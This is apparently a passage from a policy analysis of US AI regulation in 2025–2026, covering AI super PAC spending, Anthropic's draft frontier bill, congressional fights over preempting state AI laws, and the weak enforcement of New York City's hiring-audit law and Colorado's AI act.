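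Of the 28 candidates the network had backed in the primaries, 25 had won, one had lost and two had yet to face voters, according to an article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. But a group can achieve a high success rate by backing candidates who are going to win anyway. For example, White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

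Leading the Future was cautious in the general election, spending about $10 million, mostly on safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was about $5 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews. Andrews had called her "Data Center Darline", and voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures that night. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress. In October, before the results, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

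The results are still weak evidence about what voters think of AI rules, because many of the advertisements were about other things. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes one that praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA" and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". A super PAC can also influence legislators without winning many races. A House member who expects an $8 million campaign against anyone who sponsors an AI bill may decide not to sponsor one, and that decision would not appear in the filings. Graham's defeat probably made legislators less afraid of such campaigns, but Bores's defeat will not have eased their fears.

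### The leaked Anthropic draft

Anthropic's support for regulation came under more scrutiny in October 2026, when Politico published a draft federal bill on frontier models that the company had been sharing with congressional offices. Under the draft, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and assess each developer and its models. The developer could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found a listed type of imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it.

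The government could then block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. A model likely to enable a $600 million cyberattack that injured nobody would not meet the threshold.

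Critics objected most to how hard it would be to use even this limited power. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no deference to the department or the evaluator. The court would have to consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

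Another weak point was that the evaluators would certify themselves and the department could not set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Civil rights groups in New York City had a similar fear when the council's first draft did not say who could audit hiring software. The Anthropic draft would also displace state frontier AI laws, including the RAISE Act. Public First had spent millions defending Bores for sponsoring that act.

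Hashim credits the draft's provisions on company security and on models that escape containment. Requiring a court order also protects developers from a government that might block a model for political reasons. Hashim thinks Anthropic, which the executive branch had already targeted, was mainly trying to protect itself.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that policymakers had asked what the company's published proposals would look like as a bill. He said staff had turned them into bill text for a small number of offices, and that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted. He called its wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, was unpersuaded. He argued that a company that circulates a bill is telling legislators what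 it would accept, and that they are likely to start negotiating from there.

Mowshowitz's objection seems right about how bills develop, and Cimino's account is also plausible. Congressional offices with few technical staff ask companies for draft text, and companies tend to write rules they can accept. The split between Anthropic and Leading the Future's donors is real, but it is mostly about frontier models. Anthropic's draft would not have required employers to test their hiring software, and neither side spent its millions to get Congress to pass such a rule.

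## The view that the dispute over state authority blocked a federal law

Companies and consumer groups have both asked Congress for national AI rules, but they disagree about what those rules should do to state laws. Most companies want one federal law to replace the many state ones, while consumer groups and most state officials want a federal minimum that states can exceed. On this view, Congress has passed neither kind of law because each side would rather keep the existing state laws than accept the other side's bill.

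People on both sides of the dispute hold some version of this view. In *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a report for the liberal Center for American Progress, Alvarez (2025) complains that the companies now demanding uniform rules fought the federal privacy bills that would have provided them. In *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, Jung (2026) is more sympathetic to preemption but thinks it will not happen without a bipartisan compromise.

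### Why each side might prefer no law

Suppose a national retailer spends $600,000 a year complying with state and city AI rules, and complying with a proposed federal law would cost it $500,000 a year (both figures are invented). If the federal law is a ceiling that replaces the state and city rules, the retailer saves $100,000 a year. If it is a floor that leaves those rules in place, the retailer pays to comply with both, up to $1.1 million a year, or less if the duties overlap. So the retailer prefers a ceiling to the current rules, and the current rules to a floor.

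A consumer group in a state with strong laws ranks the options in the opposite order. A federal floor would add to the rights residents already have, while a ceiling could take some of them away, so the group would rather have no federal law than a ceiling. Since most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, each side usually has enough allies there to stop the other's bill.

A deal is still possible. The retailer would accept a ceiling with federal duties that cost up to $600,000, and the consumer group might accept one if the duties were strong enough to make up for the lost state rights. State laws also make a deal more attractive to companies. If the retailer's state costs rose to $900,000, it would accept much heavier federal duties in exchange for a ceiling. It would most prefer a moratorium without federal rules, because it would get the ceiling and pay nothing.

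Congress has made this kind of bargain before, on credit reports. In 1996 it barred states from regulating some aspects of credit reporting until the start of 2004. As the deadline approached, lenders wanted to keep the bar. Congress made it permanent in December 2003, and in the same law it gave consumers free annual credit reports and new protections against identity theft. Lenders were more willing to accept new duties because the bar would have expired if Congress did nothing.

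### The privacy bills of 2022 and 2024

The American Data Privacy and Protection Act is the best evidence that a similar bargain could work for algorithms. It would have required the largest holders of personal data to assess their algorithms every year for harms such as discrimination and report to the FTC. It would also have displaced most state privacy laws. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it 53 to 2 in July 2022, while the Algorithmic Accountability Act sat in one of its subcommittees. Republicans who had not sponsored a bill requiring impact assessments voted for one that also gave companies a national standard.

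Both votes against the privacy bill came from California Democrats, Anna Eshoo and Nanette Barragán. California voters had strengthened the state's privacy law in a 2020 ballot measure, and the state's privacy agency opposed any federal law that would weaken it. Attorney General Rob Bonta and nine other state attorneys general asked Congress to set a minimum standard that states could exceed. The committee had tried to win over Californians by letting the state's agency enforce the federal law, and it had exempted several state laws, including Illinois's biometric privacy act. Alvarez cites this kind of selective preemption as a more thoughtful model than a blanket ban.

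Nancy Pelosi, who was both Speaker of the House and a member from San Francisco, said in September 2022 that the bill did not guarantee the same protections as California's law, and the House never voted on it. Californians made up nearly a fifth of House Democrats, so a Speaker from any state would have hesitated to pass a bill over their objections.

The bill also faced objections besides preemption. Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, thought its enforcement was too weak. The US Chamber of Commerce also opposed the bill, partly because it let individuals sue. Even if California had dropped its objection, the bill would have had a hard time in the Senate.

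Cantwell helped write the next version, the American Privacy Rights Act of 2024, which would also have displaced most state privacy laws. Fifteen attorneys general, led by Bonta, again asked for a federal floor that states could exceed. But civil rights groups turned against the bill only after a new draft removed its protections against discrimination. This suggests that some consumer advocates were willing to give up state authority for strong enough federal rights, contrary to the claim that they will accept only a floor.

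### The moratorium of 2025

In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into their budget bill, offering consumer groups nothing in exchange. It would have barred states from enforcing existing or new laws that limited or regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The ban would have covered New York City's bias audit requirement, the Illinois interview law and Colorado's AI act.

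The moratorium made an exception for state laws that "facilitate" AI, but the exception would have been hard to apply. A state might, for example, let hospitals use diagnostic software without a doctor's approval as long as they register it first. Such a law both helps and restricts AI, and a court would have had to decide which effect counted. Alvarez notes that companies, as well as the federal government, could have gone to court over such questions.

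The House passed the budget bill 215 to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for it, then said she had not known about the moratorium and would have voted no, which would have defeated the bill.

Republicans had put the moratorium in a budget bill because the Senate can pass such bills with a simple majority. However, the Byrd rule keeps out provisions that have little to do with federal money. To get around the rule, the Senate Commerce Committee tied the moratorium to a broadband grant program, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. States that wanted the money would have to stop enforcing their AI laws.

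The rewrite created a dispute about how much money was at stake. Senator Cruz's bill added $500 million to the program, about $9 million for each of the 56 eligible states and territories. But Alvarez read the text as putting the whole $42.5 billion program at risk, an average of about $760 million each. Very few states would give up that much to keep their AI laws, though a state might give up $9 million.

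Cruz then agreed on a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican whose state had passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices. Blackburn soon abandoned the compromise, saying that Congress should not block state laws until it had passed its own protections for children and online privacy. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Cruz voted with the majority, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it.

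The Senate's opposition to preemption was weaker than the lopsided vote suggests. Republicans held 53 seats and could lose only three votes, and several Republican senators had already objected. Once Blackburn withdrew her support, the moratorium was going to fail, so its supporters had no reason to go on record for it. Alvarez blames the defeat on drafting problems and the budget rules, and warns that most senators do not necessarily oppose the idea.

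Those factors do not explain why the next attempt failed. In November 2025 House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. The defense bill is not subject to the Byrd rule, but it needs 60 votes in the Senate. Democrats objected, and so did enough Republicans that the leaders gave up in early December. President Trump signed his executive order against state AI laws a few days later.

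### Why Republicans in the states resisted

In June 2025, seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked congressional leaders to drop the moratorium. Their opposition was surprising because Republicans are usually more sympathetic than Democrats to business complaints about regulation.

The governors had signed AI laws of their own. Texas had just passed an AI act, Utah had rules for mental health chatbots, and Tennessee had a law on voices. Many of these laws dealt with children, sexual images or fraud, and regulating these is popular with conservative voters. Few Republican officials would want to explain Cruz's version of the moratorium to voters because, unlike the House version, it did not exempt criminal laws. Alvarez points out that it could have blocked a Utah law that criminalizes AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

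Many conservatives also distrust large technology companies and dislike federal control of the states. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida called the proposal a subsidy to big technology firms. Representative Chip Roy of Texas, one of the most conservative members of the House, called preemption a "non-starter" in 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Such members would probably oppose a ceiling even if it came with good federal rules, because they object to who makes the rules.

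State legislators can defy the White House on AI and still win elections. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah House, sponsored a bill on frontier models in 2026 that the White House called "unfixable". It died in the state Senate after the administration sent a letter opposing it. Fiefia then unseated a Republican state senator in a primary, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). One primary is weak evidence about what voters think of AI rules, but it will have reassured other Republicans who want to write them.

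This resistance complicates the bargaining argument. If the dispute had been only between companies that wanted federal law to limit state rules and Democrats who wanted it to set a minimum standard, Republicans could have passed the moratorium in 2025 without Democratic votes. They failed because some Republicans wanted states to keep their powers, and others, like Blackburn, wanted federal protections first.

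### The narrower proposals of 2026

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens", a phrase that could cover almost any of them. That month Blackburn released a draft bill that would displace state laws that conflicted with its federal rules. This was consistent with her 2025 objection to banning state AI laws without setting federal rules.

Cantwell and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, took another approach in the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would give the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation a permanent legal basis. The center would help federal agencies write voluntary best practices. Jung argues that this would let agencies occupy the whole field of AI regulation, displacing state laws by implication. That seems unlikely, because courts find field preemption where federal regulation is pervasive, and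 voluntary practices would not bind anyone.

On June 4, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, the first proposal to offer both sides something substantial. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium and now accepted federal duties on frontier developers. Trahan accepted preemption, but only for three years, and only of state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. State laws on how companies use AI would remain in force, as would general laws that do not single out AI.

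It was unclear which laws this covered. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office listed California's law on disclosing training data, part of a California law on watermarks, and the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, expected courts to go further by considering what a state law does in practice as well as what it says. In 2012, the Supreme Court held that California could not ban the sale of meat from pigs that were unable to walk, because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do. Similarly, a state law that tells chatbot operators to protect children might count as a rule on development if they could obey it only by retraining the model.

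Bullock also listed Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions among those the draft would almost certainly preempt. That is probably right only about the part that requires vendors to describe the data they used to train their software, much as the California law does. Most of the law's duties, such as explaining a rejection and offering a human review, fall on the employer or lender that uses the software, and the draft expressly protected laws on use. Job applicants in Colorado would probably have kept the right to a review, but employers might have learned less about the software.

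More than 200 state legislators from both parties and 42 states signed a letter against the draft. Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* quotes their complaint that it would override state laws without creating a federal framework to replace them. This was unfair about frontier models, for which the draft had detailed federal rules. But the legislators also feared losing laws against AI developed in ways that discriminate against workers or homebuyers, and there the complaint was reasonable because the draft did not replace those laws. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the bill would turn a floor into a federal ceiling.

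Bullock suggested a fairer exchange, in which Congress would displace only the state laws that its own rules replaced. He thought the draft's federal rules were the best anyone had proposed, but he judged the bill harmful overall because its preemption was too broad. He worried most about laws that states had not yet written. If AI became more dangerous between 2027 and 2029, the bill would have barred states from responding with new rules on development, and Congress might not have responded either.

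The three-year limit was less reassuring than it seemed because temporary preemption tends to last. The 1998 Internet Tax Freedom Act, which Alvarez mentions as a well-defined model, barred new state taxes on internet access for three years. Congress kept extending the ban and made it permanent in 2016. The bar on state credit-reporting rules also became permanent, although consumers got something in return. A consumer group that accepted a three-year ceiling would have to expect another fight when it expired, and by then companies would be used to the lighter rules.

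Obernolte and Trahan compromised on how much state authority to restrict. Their FRONTIER Act, introduced on July 23, would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in three areas: public reporting on catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office adds that states could still regulate the use of AI, protect minors and set rules for their own agencies. It mentions no three-year limit, so the sponsors seem to have accepted narrower restrictions that would last longer.

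The summary refers to "new" state obligations but also names the existing California, New York and Illinois laws as targets, so it is unclear whether it covers only new obligations. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which works on auditing, asked for assurance that state laws would stay in force until the federal replacements were ready. Without that assurance, the state rules could lapse months before the Commerce Department finished writing the federal ones.

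The bill would also displace some state law outside its section on preemption. Under *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), published by Lori Trahan's office, the licensed organizations that evaluate large developers would be immune from state lawsuits over catastrophes they failed to prevent. The only exception is a federal claim for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct. If an evaluator carelessly approved a model and a hospital chain lost $200 million in a resulting cyberattack that hurt nobody, the chain could not recover from the evaluator.

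Narrowing the preemption still changed minds. Bullock, who had called the June draft "net-negative", described the new bill as the best AI safety bill anyone had introduced, according to *What They're Saying*, from Lori Trahan's office. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a critic of the earlier draft, said the new bill was meaningfully better. The federal duties had changed too, but this is good evidence that broad preemption had reduced support for the sponsors' proposal. However, support from advocacy groups doesn't guarantee votes, and the six House members who introduced the bill were the same six who had released the draft.

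In September, John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was negotiating a Senate bill with Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that the draft would override state AI laws. Nobody had published the text, so it was unclear whether the draft resembled the moratorium or the FRONTIER Act. The dispute Stan described was mostly about who would run the safety tests. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, also found senators divided over how far to go on safety, with Cantwell raising concerns. If the negotiators could not agree on the federal rules, they had little reason to settle which state laws those rules would replace.

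Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act again in November, the month Democrats won control of Congress, and the new version preserves stronger state laws. In eighteen months, proposals had moved from a nearly complete ban on state AI laws to a federal minimum. This fits the bargaining argument, because a party that is about to control committees has less reason to make concessions for the other party's votes. But the bill will still need Republican votes in the Senate and probably Trump's signature, and companies may be less interested in a federal law that lets states go further.

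The table shows how each proposal since 2025 would have affected New York City's law on hiring audits.

| Proposal | State laws it would displace | Duration | Effect on New York City's hiring audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Nearly all that restrict AI or automated decisions | 10 years | Unenforceable |
| Cruz–Blackburn compromise, June 2025 | Similar, as a condition of broadband money | 5 years | Probably unenforceable if the state took the money |
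| White House framework, March 2026 | Those that "impose undue burdens" | Not specified | Depends on what counts as undue |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Those specifically regulating model development | 3 years | Probably none |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on frontier developers in three areas | No limit in the summary | None |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | State AI laws, extent unpublished | Unknown | Unknown |
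| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | None that are stronger | Not applicable | None |

### A bill that preempted nothing

The Algorithmic Accountability Act would leave every state law in place, and it has done worse than several of the bills in the table. Supporters of the bargaining argument could reply that they would expect this, because the bill would impose new duties on companies and give them nothing in return, so companies and their Republican allies prefer no law.

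This view would explain the lack of Republican support, but not why a Democratic-led committee never voted on the bill in 2022. There is also no public sign that Republicans offered to support the bill if its sponsors added a ceiling on state rules. The negotiations cited for this view were over other bills.

The dispute may have hurt the Algorithmic Accountability Act indirectly, even though nobody was fighting over that bill. In 2022 and 2024 the House committee put its effort into privacy bills that contained similar duties. The 2022 bill was the best chance for supporters of algorithmic accountability, and the fight over state authority, including California's objections, helped to block it. If Pelosi had brought it to the floor and the Senate had passed it, large companies would now be assessing their algorithms under federal law.

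Bills that raised no question of state authority have also failed, as the CREATE AI Act did in 2024. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, however, became law in 2025 with no clause displacing state laws, although nearly every state already had its own law on intimate images. Companies will evidently accept a federal minimum that states can exceed when the duty is narrow and opposing it would look bad.

### What differing state laws cost

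The argument for a ceiling is strongest where state laws contradict one another, rather than merely requiring duplicate reports. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the FRONTIER Act, warns that contradictory laws could force a company to build separate products for different states or stop operating in some of them. The bill's sponsors make much the same case in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), published by Jay Obernolte's office, in which Scott Peters, a California Democrat, says he prefers uniform standards to a "fifty-state patchwork".

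There is little data on the cost of compliance because most of the laws are new, and Colorado's 2024 act never took effect. New York City has enforced its audit law since 2023, but the cost of following one city's hiring rule is weak evidence of the cost of following many different rules.

Most published cost figures are forecasts, and they depend heavily on what the rules require. California's privacy agency forecast in 2024 that its planned rules on automated decisions, risk assessments and cybersecurity audits would cost businesses $3.5 billion in their first year. It narrowed the rules in 2025 and cut the forecast to $1.2 billion. Both figures estimate the cost of one state's rules, not the cost of complying with different laws in different states. A federal law with the same duties would cost companies at least as much.

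Industry arguments often blur the cost of a duty with the cost of differences between states. Suppose the employer that is hiring in Chicago, New York and Denver spends $10,000 on notices in Illinois, $50,000 on an audit in New York and $60,000 on explanations and reviews in Colorado. A federal law that required all three everywhere would not save it much. It might save a few thousand dollars in legal advice and then spend more on audits and reviews in other cities. A moratorium would save the full $120,000, but only by removing the protections. (These figures are invented too.)

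Differences between state laws do matter for small companies, because much of the compliance work is the same whatever the company's size. If it costs $30,000 to check each state's rules and adapt a product to them, complying in 20 states costs $600,000. That is 7.5% of revenue for a vendor with $8 million in sales, but 0.2% for one with $300 million. Alvarez concedes that small firms' concerns may have some basis, but argues that large companies would gain at least as much from preemption.

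The largest industry estimate, from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, is that a ten-year moratorium would save the federal government $600 billion. Most of this would have to come from faster growth, because state AI rules can raise the price of government purchases only by a limited amount. The federal government collects about 17 cents in tax per dollar of output, so an extra $60 billion a year in revenue would require about $350 billion a year in extra output, or roughly 1% of the economy on average over the decade. The extra output needed would be slightly lower if some of the savings came from cheaper purchases.

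So the estimate assumes that without a moratorium, state AI laws would make the whole economy nearly 1% smaller. Most of the laws in force in 2025 were narrow, so an effect that large is hard to believe. It would be more plausible if many states passed laws much stricter than Colorado's and companies delayed using AI as a result. But by 2025 Virginia, Texas and Colorado were already backing away from broad laws. The estimate also leaves out any benefit from the laws, such as jobs or loans that people would otherwise have lost to a faulty system.

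States have also copied one another, which makes their laws easier to comply with. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that frontier bills in California, New York and Michigan all required large developers to publish safety protocols. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around such frameworks. According to Bullock, the transparency rules that California, New York and Illinois eventually passed are substantially identical, and the Great American AI Act copied parts of California's rules almost word for word. A developer could write one framework and use most of it in all three states.

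Even closely matched federal and state rules can differ in ways that matter. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the state laws count harm as a catastrophe only if it comes from a single incident, while the June draft did not specify that. If a model helped criminals carry out thirty separate thefts of $40 million each, the $1.2 billion total would exceed the draft's $1 billion threshold, but no single theft would come close to the states' threshold.

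The laws on automated decisions have converged much less. The same interview software brings different duties in New York, Illinois and Colorado, and the laws differ in which software they cover. The multistate group of legislators tried to prevent this by agreeing on common definitions, but only Colorado passed a bill based on the group's work, and the state has since repealed that law. Employers and lenders therefore have a better case for uniform rules than frontier developers do. Yet since the moratorium failed, the proposals with published text have mostly offered uniformity to frontier developers, who already face similar laws from state to state.

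## The view that the laws that passed were weak or were undone

No company ever had to obey Colorado's 2024 act. New York City's audit law did take effect, but researchers who searched for the audits for more than a year found them for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

Evidence like this supports the skeptical view that states and cities passed rules that cost companies little and retreated when a rule would have cost more. On this view, the gap between them and Congress is smaller than it looks. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) comes close to this view. It calls Local Law 144 a first-in-the-nation measure but describes the laws enacted around the country as limited in number and reach.

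If the laws that passed were weak or were undone, companies should have found the surviving laws easy to avoid, and lawmakers should have dropped the expensive duties and kept the cheap ones. The best evidence on avoidance comes from New York City, and the best evidence on what lawmakers dropped comes from Colorado.

### What employers posted in New York City

Employers must post their audits, so outsiders can count them. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 Cornell students searched for the audits of 391 employers in October and November 2023, about four months after enforcement began. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, checking its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. They found that 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice telling applicants about the software. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and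 12 a notice.

These counts are probably a little low. The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers emailed to applicants. The sample also came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, and the results might differ for warehouses or restaurant chains.

A missing audit does not prove a violation. The employer may not use such software, or may have decided that the law does not cover how it uses the software. It may also have paid for an audit and illegally kept the result private. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot tell whether an employer with no posted audit is breaking the law. When they wrote to the employers to ask, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them.

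Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched for longer and found 116 audits by November 2024, in 44 reports from 31 organizations. The law requires a new audit every year, but they found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of the employers without one may have stopped using the software.

The audits varied in quality. Some used randomly generated applicant scores, which will show almost no bias between groups whatever the real software does. Several employers posted what looked like the same results for software from HireVue, the video interview vendor. This may have been legal, since the city's rule allows employers to pool data, but readers could not tell how much of the data came from each employer.

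The most common problem was missing information about applicants. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown. Suppose the software passes 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, and another 50 applicants did not state their sex. The women's impact ratio, their pass rate divided by the men's, is 0.90 without those 50 applicants. If all 50 were women and the software rejected them all, the women's true pass rate would be 45 ÷ 150 = 30%, and the ratio would be 0.60. If it passed them all, the ratio would be about 1.27. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could fall below four-fifths if all the missing people belonged to a single group, an assumption they acknowledge is extreme. The figure was 28% when they assumed that the missing applicants resembled the others.

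Even so, more than half of the audits contained at least one ratio below four-fifths. The earlier Cornell study had found only nine such ratios out of 386. The results differ less than they seem to, because each audit reports many ratios and the later study counted an audit if even one of them was low.

### Why employers can decide that the law does not cover them

Under New York City's rule, software usually needs no audit if it counts for no more than an employer's other criteria, and the employer decides how much it counts. Two employers can buy the same product and reach different conclusions about whether it needs an audit, and neither has to report its conclusion to anyone. Applicants have no formal way to challenge that conclusion.

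An employer might say, for example, that a video score and a phone interview each count for half of its decision. If its recruiters phone only the top scorers, the score alone determines who gets a call, and the law probably requires an audit. But only the recruiters know how they choose whom to phone.

Some employers seem to have misread the rule or interpreted it in their own favor. The Cornell students found statements assuring applicants that a company did not rely *solely* on software, but the law still applies if the software counts for more than any other factor. One employer prefaced its posted audit with a long disclaimer saying that the law did not cover its tool.

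For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other practitioners between July 2023 and January 2024. Some who knew how the rule was drafted said that vendors and large employers had lobbied to narrow it. In the last round of public comments, civil society groups often asked the city to drop the "substantially assist" test, while industry groups asked it to keep the test, which it did. One auditor said clients' first question was whether an audit was a good use of money.

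Publishing an audit was probably not worthwhile for many employers. Using a tool for a year without an audit could bring at most about $547,500 in fines ($1,500 a day). If an employer thought it had a 1 in 100 chance of paying that, the expected cost would be about $5,500, but posting an audit with a ratio of 0.70 would give rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination case. Such a case can settle for less than a year of maximum fines. In 2023 a tutoring company paid $365,000 to settle the EEOC's first case over hiring software. Keeping quiet is attractive mainly because the chance of a fine is so low. Several auditors said they had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it.

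The law sets no limit on bias, so its effect depends on other people using the published figures. The EEOC was the most obvious agency to use them, but in April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact cases the lowest priority. Applicants who can find the audit can still sue.

### The State Comptroller's audit

New York's State Comptroller, whose office audits state and city agencies, examined the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025. In a December 2025 report, the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective".

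DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department reviewed the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations. Some of these may not be actual violations, and one company could account for several, but the difference is too large to be explained by a few borderline calls. The department had a workbook for investigations and could have asked the city's technology office for help, but it largely used neither.

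The department had also picked an unrepresentative group of companies. It took the 32 from lists of companies with published audits, compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The group therefore included only employers that had at least tried to comply, and left out any that used a covered tool and posted nothing.

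The complaint system was no better at finding such companies. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's information line, 75% of the calls never reached the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. One operator told a caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. The department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page invites complaints about employers that used a covered tool without an audit or notice, but applicants who never got a notice are unlikely to know that a tool was used. The low number of complaints is therefore almost no evidence that employers were complying.

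The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it relied mostly on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to route complaints properly, check whether employers renew their audits each year, and ask for demonstrations of the software. It declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violators without a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. What it declined matters more than what it accepted, because a department that waits for complaints will seldom hear about employers that post nothing.

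Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and produced about a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected. DCI and law firms such as DLA Piper gain if employers fear enforcement, so their predictions of a crackdown deserve some skepticism, though their figures come from the Comptroller.

Mayor Zohran Mamdani took office in January 2026, a few weeks after the report, and put the department under Sam Levine, who had run consumer protection at the FTC during the Biden administration. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert to the law firm's clients, says the department has more money and staff and a new division for data analysis, and advises companies to make a list of their automated hiring tools. In the fall, Levine gave a speech that stressed enforcing existing laws on AI, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens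 workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. But the first initiatives WilmerHale lists concern pricing and subscriptions, and an employer deciding whether to pay for an audit will want to see that the city has fined someone. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they published in mid-2025.

The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees, but it does not close the gap in the 2021 law.

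### Illinois

The Illinois video interview law fits the skeptical view even better, because it has no penalties and no enforcer for its main duties. An applicant whose interview was secretly scored by a program has no obvious place to complain. Employers also decide for themselves whether they have to report applicants' race, much as New York City employers decide whether they need an audit.

Applicants who objected to video interviews in Illinois have had more success with an older law. The state's 2008 biometric privacy act lets people sue companies that collect face scans without written consent, for $1,000 per careless violation or $5,000 per reckless one. Applicants sued HireVue under the act in 2022, and a federal judge allowed the case to continue in 2024. This supports the civil rights groups that asked New York City for a right to sue, who had good reason to think that right would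 matter.

The state's later laws fit the skeptical view less well. Illinois's rules grew stricter between 2019 and 2024, as companies used the software more. The ban on discriminatory results has applied only since January 2026, and cases before the Department of Human Rights often take more than a year, so little can be learned from the ban's first year about how well it works. Employers were already liable for many of the same results under federal law, which made the ban easier to accept. The ban became more valuable once federal agencies lost interest in disparate impact.

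### Colorado's 2025 amendments

Colorado's 2024 act was the only one of these laws that would have cost many kinds of companies a significant amount, and legislators began trying to change it almost at once. Rodriguez and Titone, two of its sponsors, introduced amendments on April 28, 2025, nine days before the session ended. Their bill, SB 25-318, would have narrowed the definition of algorithmic discrimination, exempted more small companies and delayed most of the duties until 2027. Business and consumer groups could not agree on the bill, and on May 5 Rodriguez asked a Senate committee to kill it.

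That day Governor Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and several other leading Democrats asked the legislature to at least postpone the act until January 2027. A late attempt in the House to attach a delay to another bill also failed. The obstacles that usually protect existing laws now protected the act, since opponents had to get a bill through both chambers to change it, and the act's main sponsor was the Senate majority leader.

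Polis called the legislature back in August, mainly to close a budget gap caused by federal tax cuts, and put the AI act on the agenda. Rodriguez proposed a shorter law based on disclosure, which would have made developers and deployers share liability for discrimination. Technology companies objected to the shared liability. The two sides reached a tentative deal, but it fell apart within days, and legislators cut the bill down so that it only moved the act's start date to June 30, 2026.

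The delay lasted only five months and changed none of the act's duties, though skeptics can count it as a retreat. By then, companies had spent two legislative sessions trying to weaken the act and had only managed to postpone it.

### The 2026 replacement

Polis then turned to the Colorado AI Policy Working Group. Its March 2026 draft, *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions*, would have repealed the 2024 provisions and replaced them with new ones. Rodriguez's bill, SB 26-189, did the same under almost the same title.

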